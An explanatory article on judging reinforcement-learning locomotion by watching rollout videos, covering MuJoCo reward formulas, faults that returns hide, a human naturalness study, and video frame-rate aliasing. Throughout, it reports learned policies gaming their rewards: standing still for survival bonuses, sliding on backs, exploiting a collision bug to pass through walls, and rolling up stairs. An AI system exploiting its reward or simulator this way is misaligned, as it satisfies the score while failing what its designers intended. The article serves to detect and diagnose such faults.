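# Judging learned movement by watching rollout videos

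## What a rollout video is and what people use it for

A rollout video is a recording of a simulated body or a real robot controlled by a program that learned to move by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The program receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers who train bodies this way usually record the result and watch it. Some recordings stay in the project folder and others appear beside a published paper, but in both cases people mostly use them to judge whether the movement is believable.

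Researchers call the learned controller a policy. It maps what the body senses to motor commands, often with some randomness. *Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability of each action given the current state. A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy from a starting position to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, and it is usually the score shown in results tables. Training algorithms often use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less, so that the return from time t is R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) and so on.

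A rollout can end in two ways. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the software library of that name, distinguishes termination, where the body reaches a state that ends the run, such as a fall, from truncation, where time runs out. A viewer should know which one ended a clip.

### Walker2d and its reward

Walker2d is a standard test body in MuJoCo, a free physics engine (a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide). It is a flat figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, and it can move forward, backward, up and down but not sideways. At each control step, the policy takes in 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the parts, and outputs six torques (turning forces), one for each joint. A control step lasts 0.008 seconds, or four physics steps of 0.002 seconds each. The rollout stops after 1,000 control steps, or eight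 seconds.

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the documentation page for the environment, gives the reward for each control step as

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torques)

with speed in meters per second. The 1 is a bonus for staying up. The figure keeps earning it while its torso stays between 0.8 and 2.0 meters high and leans no more than one radian, about 57 degrees, either way. Outside those limits the rollout terminates. The torque penalty is close to nothing: commands run from −1 to 1, so a policy that drives all six joints at full strength loses 0.006 per step, and an extra six millimeters per second of speed pays for it.

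No term in this formula concerns the feet. Alternating steps, hopping with both legs together and running while dragging one leg all receive nearly the same reward, as long as the torso stays up and moves at the same speed. The formula also leaves out smoothness, symmetry, foot sliding (movement of a foot along the ground while it should be planted) and the force of each landing.

Adding the rewards into a return loses still more information. A figure that shuffles along at half a meter per second for the full eight seconds gets a return of about 1,500, and so does one that runs at an average of 4 meters per second and falls after 2.4 seconds. A figure that stands still the whole time gets about 1,000.

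The same arithmetic gives a rough speed for published scores. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports a mean Walker2d return of 3,797 for PPO, a widely used training algorithm, over ten seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run). If every rollout lasted eight seconds, the average speed was about 2.8 meters per second, a jogging pace. If some ended in falls, the others were faster. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports a best return of 11,389, which takes at least 10.4 meters per second, roughly the average speed of the men's 100-meter world record. The score doesn't show how a two-legged figure moves that fast.

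Even the simulated body differs between papers. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot has a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9; version 5 sets both to 1.9. Some papers still use an older version, for instance *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026). If the right foot slips more than the left in a clip, the difference may be partly caused by the environment, so the viewer needs the version number before attributing it to the policy.

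### Where the clips appear

Most clips are probably byproducts of training. *Recording video clips during training*, a page in the documentation for the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, describes command-line options that turn on recording and set the length of each clip and the interval between clips. Its example records 100 steps out of every 500. Isaac Lab saves the clips in the same run directory as the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. Recording slows training because the computer has to draw the scene. Farama Foundation's *Recording Agents* recommends recording a clip every 100 to 1,000 episodes during training and every episode during the final evaluation. It also shows how to upload clips to an experiment tracker, which displays them next to the reward curves.

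The other clips are for readers. The Conference on Robot Learning strongly encourages authors to send a video of at most three minutes and 250 megabytes with their 2026 submissions, according to its *Instruction for Authors*. Many groups also keep a project page with videos. Sometimes the video is the main evidence. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes teaching MuJoCo's one-legged Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 human preferences between its movements. The backflip had no predefined reward, so there is no standard return to report, and readers have to watch the video on the project page.

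News reports also rely on what people saw. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face planting to parkour* describes a study of network depth in which a simulated humanoid threw itself toward the goal with a 4-layer network, walked upright with 16 layers, and vaulted over walls with 256. A success rate alone would not have shown these differences in posture and technique.

### The advice to look

Guides to writing reinforcement learning code recommend watching the agent, largely because video can reveal problems that learning curves don't show. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* has the question "Have you visualized your agents?" near the top of its checklist, with the explanation "This will reveal things the learning curves won't tell you". Its examples are a bug and an exploit in a video game. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, ends a list of statistics to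 log, such as the mean, spread and extremes of the return, with the suggestion to watch videos "every now and then". The Farama Foundation says ten seconds of video can reveal a problem that hours of studying a reward plot did not.

A person watching a rollout video can see problems that the training algorithm misses. Irpan (2018) shows a HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure rewarded for its speed, that learned to travel while lying on its back. The policy receives a list of numbers and some positive reward, whereas the viewer sees the body from outside and already knows that running on one's feet works better. Watching is useful because it draws on knowledge that nobody wrote into the reward, but this also makes its results hard to define precisely.

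The PyTorch checklist also includes checking whether the agent favors a single component of the reward. A Walker2d agent can easily do this, because it earns the staying-up bonus without walking. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* reports that, with such bonuses, its algorithm found policies that made MuJoCo bodies stand still for a thousand steps, so the bonus had to be subtracted during training. On a learning curve, a Walker2d return of 1,000 from standing still could look like early progress. The problem is worse for the MuJoCo humanoid, whose bonus is 5 per step. Standing still earns it nearly 5,000, and one earlier group had used 2,500 as its threshold for success. A few seconds of video would show whether the agent is walking or standing still.

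### Clips that explain a number

Kostas and colleagues used video to tell readers what a return looks like. They were testing whether an unusual kind of network, trained without backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust each part of a neural network), could learn to walk at all. Their test body was the Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo figure that takes eight motor commands. Because a return means little to someone who has never seen the body move, they set a pass mark by eye. They judged that policies with an average return of about 2,600 and reasonably low variance typically walk the Ant forward with a reasonable gait and speed.

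They published clips to support this. One shows an episode with a return of 2,562, which they describe as a reasonable gait at a consistent speed. Another shows a different policy with a return of 1,571, where the Ant also moves forward consistently but is visibly awkward and inefficient. For comparison, Kostas and colleagues report an average return of 4,187 over 100 training runs of their own method, and 5,742 over 30 runs of PPO.

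This is a better use of video than most, because readers can look at the clip and disagree about what "reasonable" means. But only two points on the scale have clips, and each clip shows one episode from one policy. Another policy with a return of 2,562 might move differently, as the shuffling Walker2d and the dashing one show. Both clips also have returns well below the average of 4,187, so calling the average run effective and efficient assumes that the gait keeps improving as the return rises. The runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,630. If their average returns roughly follow a bell curve, about one run in six fell below the pass mark.

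### Three questions a viewer may be answering

When viewers ask whether a body moves well, they may be judging task success, naturalness or physical soundness. Task success is whether the body did what was asked, such as moving forward without falling. Naturalness is how much the motion looks like that of a living person or animal. Physical soundness is whether the motion could happen under real physics with realistic forces. A motion can pass on one of these and fail on another, and people switch between them while watching.

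Learned movement commonly succeeds at its task without looking natural. Simulated agents often get from one point to another without falling but move with jerky, high-frequency motion, a complaint that motivated *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018). An odd gait doesn't necessarily perform worse. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021), researchers trained two legged robots, Solo and Bolt, with and without guidance from a simple spring-and-mass model of running. The unguided policies moved unnaturally but matched or beat the guided ones on robustness and on energy used for travel, so a viewer who judged performance by how natural the movement looked would have misjudged them.

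A simulated figure can look natural and still fail, as the Walker2d does when it stands still. *Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos* (2024) reports a less obvious failure. Without a constraint on how long each foot stays in the air, its four-legged robot still moved its legs, but it slipped, tapped the ground at high frequency and made little headway. Anyone who watched only the legs could miss the failure. The standard Walker2d camera follows the figure, so the passing floor is the main sign of progress in its videos.

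Soundness is the hardest of the three to judge by eye. Suppose a Walker2d foot sinks slightly into the ground at each step, and the engine's correction pushes the body forward. The figure succeeds at the task by advancing, and it might look like a decent run, but no real floor would give it that push. Such behavior is a simulator exploit, meaning it gains reward from an error or simplification in the physics. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that this may be a problem for the MuJoCo walking benchmarks as a whole. It reports that simple random search scored well on them while producing "rather peculiar gaits", and concludes that the benchmarks had more to do with the engine's approximations than with reasonable walking. Some of the peculiar humanoid gaits are physically possible, though, since they included hopping on one leg and walking backward, which people can do.

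Many researchers still treat the look of a gait as a clue to its soundness. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) argues that a good gait is less likely to depend on simulator imperfections and more likely to carry over to a real robot. The paper contrasts policies that had prior training with one trained from scratch, whose gait was highly asymmetric, with a dragging left leg. The argument is plausible, and the results for Solo and Bolt do not refute it, because they concern robustness and energy use rather than transfer to hardware. But a clip by itself supports only a judgment about how the gait looks, and whether the gait will transfer is a further inference.

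### Why the check is informal

Viewers seldom say what would count as a pass. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), which shows simulated bodies crossing obstacle courses, calls the gaits in some runs "visually unsatisfactory" and those in others "visually pleasing". Readers can agree or disagree after watching the video, but they have nothing to measure. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) comes closer to a criterion. It plots the paths of the feet and pelvis, and the humanoid trained only on forward speed showed lower foot lift and uneven strides. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) uses a numerical criterion, the share of the gait cycle during which the simulated motion stays within one standard deviation of human recordings. It also reports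 that its joint-angle and ground-force curves come from five ten-second rollouts on flat ground, and it provides videos.

A typical clip comes without information about which policies or training runs it was chosen from. The recording tool in RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training scripts, films the latest saved policy by default, but users can choose the best one or any earlier checkpoint instead, and the resulting videos can look alike. The choice of seed also matters. Random search succeeded on Walker2d with only about 20 of 100 seeds, so a method that usually fails can still produce a clip of a good walk.

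People also don't normally keep a list of the clips they watched and left out. For numerical results, Achiam gives the familiar advice to launch fresh final runs and commit in advance to reporting whatever comes out, instead of picking the best or most interesting runs. The same guide includes advice to watch some videos now and then, but none on which to keep.

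## Faults that watching reveals and the return hides

Even an informal look can catch faults that don't show up in the return. A shuffling Walker2d and a dashing one can earn the same return, and a bigger body can vary its movement in more ways. A humanoid with 56 joints carries out 28,000 joint commands in 500 control steps. Averaging over more rollouts doesn't reveal faults that the reward has no term for. Viewers can still notice them, for example because they expect the chest and feet to point in roughly the same direction.

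### How a fault stays out of the score

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose waist, on rough terrain, turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. This happened after Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation that had come with another robot's settings. The logged statistics did not reveal the fault. The policy with the twisted waist had a higher reward than the corrected policy (27.4 versus 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% versus 5.3%).

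Bora also explains why the waist went to its limit. Suppose the reward has no term for a joint angle q, but the angle still has a small effect g(q) on the return, perhaps through balance. If g rises steadily across the joint's range, even very slightly, the best angle is the upper limit, q_max. Adding a penalty −μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the rest angle and μ sets the strength, moves the best angle back inside the range as long as the slope of g stays below 2μ(q_max − q₀). So a joint whose angle the reward ignores tends to end up at an extreme, where a viewer can easily see the fault.

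A weak penalty can fail too. When Bora's humanoid was commanded to stand still, it received a tracking reward of exp(−v²/σ²), where v is drift speed and σ is 0.5. This function is flat near zero and still gives 0.85 of the full reward at 0.2 meters per second, so for small drifts, any benefit proportional to speed outweighs the lost reward. The policy crept forward on every command to stand, and Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. At 0.2 meters per second, a humanoid moves 1.6 meters in eight seconds, which is obvious in a video if the floor has markings. A penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

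Averaging can also hide a fault in something the researcher does measure. Bora tried to teach the same humanoid to lift one leg, and the training program made the target movement larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the program enlarged the movement seven times and never held it back. But the hip of the lifting leg was missing its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians, and anyone watching would have seen that both feet stayed on the ground. An error of that size in one of ten joints, lasting about 30% of the motion, adds only 0.03 radians to the average.

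These examples all come from one researcher's work on one continuously trained policy. They show how a fault can be missing from the numbers, but not how often this happens.

### The Puppeteer study

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) has better evidence because it compares returns with the judgments of outside viewers. In its method, Puppeteer, a low-level controller learns to reproduce 836 clips of recorded human motion. A high-level controller then learns each task by sending the low-level controller target positions for the head, hands and feet. The paper mainly compares Puppeteer with TD-MPC2, an existing algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. TD-MPC2 controlled the joints directly and learned without human recordings.

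Both methods trained a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints on eight tasks, including running along a corridor, jumping over hurdles and gaps, climbing stairs and going around walls. Five tasks give the policy camera images and reward it in proportion to its forward speed. The other three give it no images and reward movement in any direction, and none of the eight rewards it for looking human.

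Averaged over three seeds, the two methods had comparable returns on seven of the eight tasks. TD-MPC2 did better on the eighth, the stairs, so someone choosing by return would have preferred it only there.

The researchers showed 46 undergraduate and graduate students, from several universities and disciplines, pairs of clips about ten seconds long, one from Puppeteer and one from TD-MPC2, and asked which looked more natural. Viewers chose Puppeteer in about 96% of responses, rated the two as equal in 4%, and never chose TD-MPC2. The preference was especially strong on the stairs, where Puppeteer walked up and TD-MPC2 learned to "roll" up at a higher forward speed. The quotation marks are the paper's, and a reader has to watch the clip to see how TD-MPC2 actually moved.

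A method trained on human recordings should be expected to look more human. The result matters because nearly every viewer saw a clear difference that did not show up in the returns. The outcome was so one-sided that the modest number of viewers is not much of a worry. But the test only ranks two methods, and Puppeteer could win every pair just by having the less bad gait, so we can't tell from it how close Puppeteer comes to a real person.

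The paper supports the viewers' verdict with two numerical proxies for naturalness, both from the hurdles task and both averaged over three seeds:

| | TD-MPC2 | Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length during training (control steps) | 70.7 ± 5.5 | 100.6 ± 1.0 |
| Average torso height at the end of training (cm) | 85.9 ± 4.7 | 96 ± 0.2 |

Episode length is a poor proxy for naturalness because it mostly measures how long the figure lasts before it falls, which is closer to task success. Puppeteer also had an advantage on this measure, since its low-level controller could already move like a person when training on the task began. Torso height is a better proxy. TD-MPC2's figure carried its torso about ten centimeters lower than Puppeteer's, which a viewer would probably see as a crouch. But a figure can hold its torso at the right height and still move very strangely, so neither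 measure could replace the viewers.

The rule for ending an episode also affected the results. Each episode stopped after 500 steps, or as soon as any part of the body other than a foot touched the floor. Without the contact rule, TD-MPC2 degenerated into what the paper calls "highly unrealistic behavior", so the viewers judged TD-MPC2 only after the rule had removed its worst behavior. The rule isn't part of the reward, but it works like a strong penalty, since a figure that touches the floor with a hand or a knee loses any reward it could have earned afterward. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists termination rules, torque limits and control frequency among the design choices that strongly affect whether learned locomotion succeeds. When clips from two papers look different, these settings are worth comparing before crediting the algorithm.

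### Other cases, from 2017 to 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gave an early warning about Swimmer, a MuJoCo figure in a water-like environment. Video replays showed that a policy can settle into curling up and flailing without properly swimming. The learning curve still rises to a return of about 130, so training looks successful. That return would rank second among the average Swimmer returns in the same paper, which were 214 for TRPO, 107 for PPO, 50 for ACKTR and 31 for DDPG. Henderson and colleagues concluded that researchers should show the learned policy in action as well as its returns.

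The HalfCheetah that traveled on its back is a similar case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) guesses that the policy first learned to fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still. It then learned to do a backflip with one large burst of force, which earned a little more. Once it was backflipping consistently, learning to slide along on its back was probably easier than learning to get up and run. Each step raised the reward, so a learning curve would have shown steady progress.

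Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI researchers (BAIR), lists jittering, asymmetric gaits and excessive limb movement as common faults in learned movement. The article accompanied *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper in which Peng, Abbeel and colleagues trained simulated characters to imitate recorded motion. They attribute much of the problem to simple objectives, such as forward progress or a target speed, and say that extra penalties for effort or impact often bring only modest improvements.

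Imitation also has visible failures. The Robohub article describes a character learning a backflip from a recording. Normally, some episodes start in the middle of the flip, and an episode ends when the character falls. When the researchers started every episode from the same pose, the character hopped backward instead of flipping. When they let episodes continue after a fall, it dropped to the ground and mimed the backflip there. The reward measured how closely its pose matched the recording, and a character lying on the ground can still match some of the joint angles.

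More recent algorithms still produce such faults. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot with two algorithms and the same reward. PPO produced a natural walk, but FastTD3, their faster method, produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot. They suggest that the reward had probably been tuned for PPO. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait too, but PPO trained with the new reward walked too slowly to be useful. They say that return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. A reward that gives good-looking movement with one algorithm may not do so with another, so the videos need checking again after a change of algorithm.

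The last case involves the physics engine. *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, a bug report by the GitHub user abagaria (issue 259 for the Gymnasium-Robotics library), describes a four-legged Ant that could pass through the walls of its maze. This happened rarely at first, but the training algorithm rewarded the Ant for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it got through the walls more reliably as training went on. A success rate for reaching the goal would count these rollouts along with those in which the Ant went around the walls.

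### What an odd gait is evidence of

A gait that looks odd is often not cheating. It can be a good solution for an odd body, use a freedom that the reward doesn't penalize, or exploit the simulator. It can also mean that training got stuck on a poor gait, as with Irpan's HalfCheetah. Irpan considers this much more common than clever exploitation of a reward, but there are no good figures to check him against. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behavior across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, but it selected them for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behavior is.

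The easiest evidence to gather is the return, compared across seeds. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* reports that its humanoids moved very differently from one seed to the next. Some of these differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggested that those runs were stuck in a local optimum, a gait that no small change improves. Other differences did not affect performance, which suggested that they were alternative ways of solving the task.

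This reasoning also applies to odd gaits that score higher than the ordinary-looking ones, such as TD-MPC2's on the stairs. As far as the return is concerned, these gaits are not stuck. Either the odd movement is better for that body, or the figure is earning reward that its designers didn't mean to give. The comparison requires some ordinary-looking runs. If every seed produces an odd gait, the researcher has to get a normal one some other way, for example by training on human recordings.

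Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, built a 25-centimeter robot modeled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. It has four telescoping legs side by side and can roll by using the corners of its feet as the spokes of a wheel. The roll is stable, though to a viewer who expects walking it looks like the robot is falling over repeatedly. Sripada and Warrier derived the conditions for stability from the mechanics, without any learning, and the physical robot then rolled at about 0.51 meters per second. Its cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, was about 0.145, comparable to the best robots of this type.

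They also trained a policy in simulation with the outer hip joints locked at 90 degrees. It learned nearly the same roll, with a similar center-of-mass path, the same speed and a cost of transport of 0.18. An independent calculation and a working robot are about the strongest evidence an odd gait can have, although only the hand-derived controller ran on the hardware.

The same robot also shows that we can learn little from a movement's oddness alone. Without the locked joints, changes to the reward never produced a proper roll. When the reward for spinning dominated, the simulated robot rocked in place, which earned that reward. Rolling and rocking both look strange, but only rolling moves the robot forward. Plotting each term of the reward separately would also expose the rocking, because the spin term would be high and the forward term close to zero.

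**Unpriced freedoms.** Peng and colleagues name *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* as an example of "extraneous upper body motion, peculiar gaits, and unrealistic posture". The paper's own text doesn't discuss the arms, but its humanoid reward makes flailing easy to understand. For each control step it is

reward = min(vₓ, v_max) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

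where vₓ is forward speed, v_max is a cap that was usually 4 meters per second, v_y is sideways speed, y is the distance from the middle of the track and u is the list of motor commands. Nothing here concerns the position of the arms. Their effort counts only through the term for motor commands. If commands run from −1 to 1, driving one arm motor at full strength costs 0.02 per step, which about two extra centimeters per second of forward speed would repay. Flailing is close to free, and nobody has to suppose that it does the figure any good. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017), in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, give the general reason: movements that emerge from scratch often don't look human.

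Arm movement that the reward barely penalizes could still be useful, for instance for balance. To find out, the researcher can lock the arms or penalize their movement more, train again and compare. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison of a humanoid with fixed arms, one with free arms, and one whose reward included a term for angular momentum, the body's amount of rotation. Over ten walking steps, the humanoid with free arms produced the highest peak twisting moment between the feet and the ground, higher even than the one with fixed arms. The humanoid with the angular-momentum reward kept this moment low and had a success rate about 23% higher than the fixed-arm version when disturbed. So arm movement can help a great deal, but if the reward has no term for it, it may do harm that the return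 doesn't show.

A reward without an arm term doesn't always lead to flailing. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a humanoid learned to swing each arm forward with the opposite leg, as people do, although its reward didn't constrain arm swing and it had no recording to copy. The paper suggests that the swing may save energy, since the reward included energy terms. This is plausible, but *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* also penalized motor commands, and its humanoid still flailed its arms. The two projects also differ in several other ways.

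Bora's twisted waist shows why the retraining step matters. The twisted policy fell about half as often as the corrected one, so the twist may have helped, perhaps by bracing the body on rough ground, even though it looks like a pure fault on video. Part of the gap in reward could come from a penalty on the corrected policy's waist, but this wouldn't explain the falls. A researcher who wants a robot that faces forward should still fix the waist, but should expect some loss of performance.

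The FastTD3 result suggests another test, training with a different algorithm and the same reward. If the second algorithm reaches a similar return without the abrupt arm movements, they weren't necessary for that return.

**Simulator exploits.** The evidence for a simulator exploit has to come from the physics. The Ant in the maze is an unusually clear case because solid bodies don't pass through walls, so one clip is almost enough to establish the fault. Some doubt remains because some simulators draw one shape and use a simpler one for collisions, so two bodies can overlap on screen without overlapping in the physics. The Ant also passes through walls more often as training goes on. A random glitch would keep happening at about the same rate, so this one is probably increasing the agent's reward.

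Most exploits are hard to recognize on video. The Robohub article warns that simplified models let characters develop movements that are infeasible in the real world, and a viewer often can't tell such a movement from one that is merely ugly. The researcher can replay the same trained policy with a shorter physics step, different friction or another physics engine, and see whether the movement's advantage disappears. This takes minutes because it needs no new training. Logged energy use and contact forces can then help locate the cause.

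If an odd gait keeps its return when replayed under several changes to the physics, it probably doesn't depend on a particular flaw. A gait that collapses is harder to interpret, because it may have exploited a flaw or may just be fragile. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* tested policies under changed friction, rougher ground, weaker or stronger motors, and slopes. Policies trained on flat ground sometimes coped notably worse than those trained on hurdles, but this doesn't show that the flat-ground policies had exploited a flaw.

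These tests partly explain why TD-MPC2 rolls up the stairs. The roll earned a higher return than walking, so training hadn't got stuck on a lower-scoring gait. The reward was for forward speed and didn't penalize awkward posture or hard impacts, so any fast way of climbing scored well. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is fair given that its aim was natural movement. The roll might also depend on how the physics engine handles contact between the body and the edges of the steps. The video can't show whether it does, but replaying the policy with different contact settings would test it.

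## Recording a video that can show the fault

Any clip will show a waist twisted to its limit or a figure sliding along on its back, because these faults are large and last for seconds. Smaller or faster faults may not be visible, depending on how often the recorder renders a frame, how large the body appears, where the camera is and what the floor looks like.

### Three clocks

A simulated rollout uses three time intervals. The physics engine updates the body's state once per physics step. The policy issues a new command once per control step, and the engine holds that command fixed until the next one. The recorder draws pictures at a third interval, which sets the frame rate, or the number of pictures per second of motion.

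In Gymnasium, the frame_skip setting determines how many physics steps make up a control step. The physics and control steps below come from the Farama Foundation's Walker2d, Half Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid pages. The other columns are calculated from these values.

| Body | Physics step (s) | Control step (s) | Commands per second | Commands per picture at 30 pictures per second | Fastest possible command oscillation (Hz) |
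|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.002 | 0.008 (4 physics steps) | 125 | 4.2 | 62.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 0.05 (5 physics steps) | 20 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Ant | 0.01 | 0.05 (5 physics steps) | 20 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Humanoid | 0.003 | 0.015 (5 physics steps) | 67 | 2.2 | 33 |

(The Humanoid page also gives the physics step as 0.001 seconds in one place, but its own calculation uses 0.003.)

Walker2d's default control step is unusually short. It is below the range of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds that the Farama Foundation recommended for people loading their own robots when it announced version 5 of these environments. At 30 frames per second, a video of Walker2d skips about three commands out of four, while a video of HalfCheetah or Ant has at least one frame for every command.

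Playback speed can also mislead. If a recorder draws one picture per control step and the player shows 30 pictures per second, a rollout of 1,000 control steps takes 33 seconds to watch, whatever the body. Walker2d's rollout covers only eight seconds of simulated time, so it plays in slow motion and the body will seem to float. HalfCheetah's covers 50 seconds, so it plays at one and a half times its real speed and the body will seem to hurry. A fall gives a rough check on playback speed, since an object dropped from 1.25 meters, the height at which Walker2d's torso starts, lands after half a second.

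### Motion that falls between the pictures

Pictures taken at a rate s can represent only oscillations slower than s/2. A faster oscillation, at frequency f, appears at a false frequency equal to the difference between f and the nearest whole multiple of s. This effect, called temporal aliasing, is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn slowly or stand still.

If a Walker2d policy flips the sign of one command at every control step, a full cycle takes two steps, or 0.016 seconds, so the command oscillates at 62.5 Hz. A recorder that keeps every fourth frame captures 31.25 frames per second, close to the usual 30. Four steps are exactly two cycles, so every frame shows the leg at the same phase and the oscillation is invisible in the video. At exactly 30 frames per second, the nearest multiple of the frame rate is 60 Hz, so the 62.5 Hz tremor appears as a 2.5 Hz sway, slow enough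 to look like part of the gait.

Keeping a picture for every control step barely helps, because 125 pictures per second is exactly twice the frequency of a 62.5 Hz oscillation, which is right at the sampling limit. If the force on a leg is constant within each control step and reverses between steps, the leg swings out and returns to the same point by the next reversal, so pictures taken at the reversals always show it in the same place. Only pictures taken between the reversals, at the physics steps, can show the swing.

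The swing is also tiny. For a smooth oscillation,

displacement = acceleration / (2πf)²

where both quantities are measured from the middle of the swing to its peak. With an acceleration of 50 m/s², about five times gravity, and f at 62.5 Hz, the displacement is 0.3 millimeters. If a 1.5-meter figure is 300 pixels tall, each pixel covers 5 millimeters, so the leg moves about a fifteenth of a pixel. A close-up that spreads 20 centimeters over 1,000 pixels would make the same motion about one and a half pixels.

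Slower tremors are much easier to see because, for a given acceleration, the distance a part moves falls with the square of the frequency. The same acceleration at 10 Hz, the fastest that HalfCheetah or Ant can alternate, moves a part by 13 millimeters. A viewer can therefore detect jitter reasonably well by eye in those two bodies, but watching is nearly useless for detecting it in Walker2d at its fastest.

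Slowing down an existing 30-frame-per-second video doesn't recover the motion between frames. The engine computes 500 states for each second of Walker2d's motion, and the video keeps 30 of them. Slower playback just shows those 30 frames for longer. Software that inserts extra frames has to estimate the missing poses, normally on the assumption that the body moved smoothly from one frame to the next, which is what the viewer is trying to check. Slow playback still helps with a fault that spans several frames, such as a foot that drags for a fifth of a second. But if a foot touches the ground for 10 milliseconds, the video has only a 30% chance of containing a frame of it.

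### Do learned policies behave like this?

There are good reasons to expect a policy to flip between full forward and full reverse torque. Engineers call this bang-bang control: the controller uses only the two extremes. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues looked for it in the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate set of MuJoCo tasks with its own walker, cheetah and humanoid. They sorted the commands from 1,000 steps of each trained policy into 11 bins per joint. The policies could output any value in the range but consistently output the extremes, most clearly on the Walker, the Quadruped and a finger that spins an object.

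Seyde and colleagues then trained policies that could output only the extremes of the range. These generally scored about as well as ordinary policies across four training algorithms. In another test, an extremes-only policy trained to copy an ordinary one did well on every task they tried except the Humanoid. This suggests that using the middle of the range mostly added little to the ordinary policies' scores.

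The explanation comes from optimal control theory. Let a be a single command between −1 and 1, and let b be the future reward the policy gains per unit of a. With no penalty on commands, the policy should maximize b × a, so the best command is 1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative. With a penalty of k × a², the best command becomes b/(2k), which lies inside the range only when the magnitude of b is less than 2k.

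In Walker2d's reward, k is 0.001, so full torque is the best choice once b exceeds 0.002. For the Ant, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 500 times as high. This calculation is idealized, since real policies are imperfect and b changes with the command. Still, Walker2d has the weakest penalty and the fastest commands of the four bodies, so it is the most likely to have jitter that nobody can see.

But extreme commands don't have to alternate quickly. A policy can hold a hip at full torque for a fifth of a second and then reverse it, which produces an ordinary leg swing. The bins used by Seyde and colleagues show how often each command occurred but not the order, so evidence for fast switching has to come from measurements of switching frequency.

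*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on several bodies and scores the high-frequency content of the commands, with lower scores for smoother ones. On a Walker task, plain PPO had an average return of 3,510 and a score of 1.68. CAPS, an earlier method that penalizes differences between commands, had a return of 3,626 and a score of 0.51. The difference in return is small compared with the standard deviations (582 and 666), but the jitter differs by a factor of three. The paper's proposed method, which increases the penalty gradually during training, reached a return of 4,071 with a score of 0.41, so smoother commands did not reduce the return on this task.

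Other recent work points the same way, with a lot of variation:

- *Athena-WBC* (2026) trained a whole-body humanoid controller with and without terms for smoothness. The version without them had more high-frequency energy in its commands than the reference controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.
- *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted commands above 95% of the limit. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one training method and 92.3% with another.
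- *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) takes the success of extreme commands as its starting point, and adds finer ones only where they seem worth having.

The humanoid result is the most useful for deciding how to record. With the same body and task, a policy's commands can be almost never extreme or almost always extreme, so you can't tell from the environment's name whether a policy needs a closer look.

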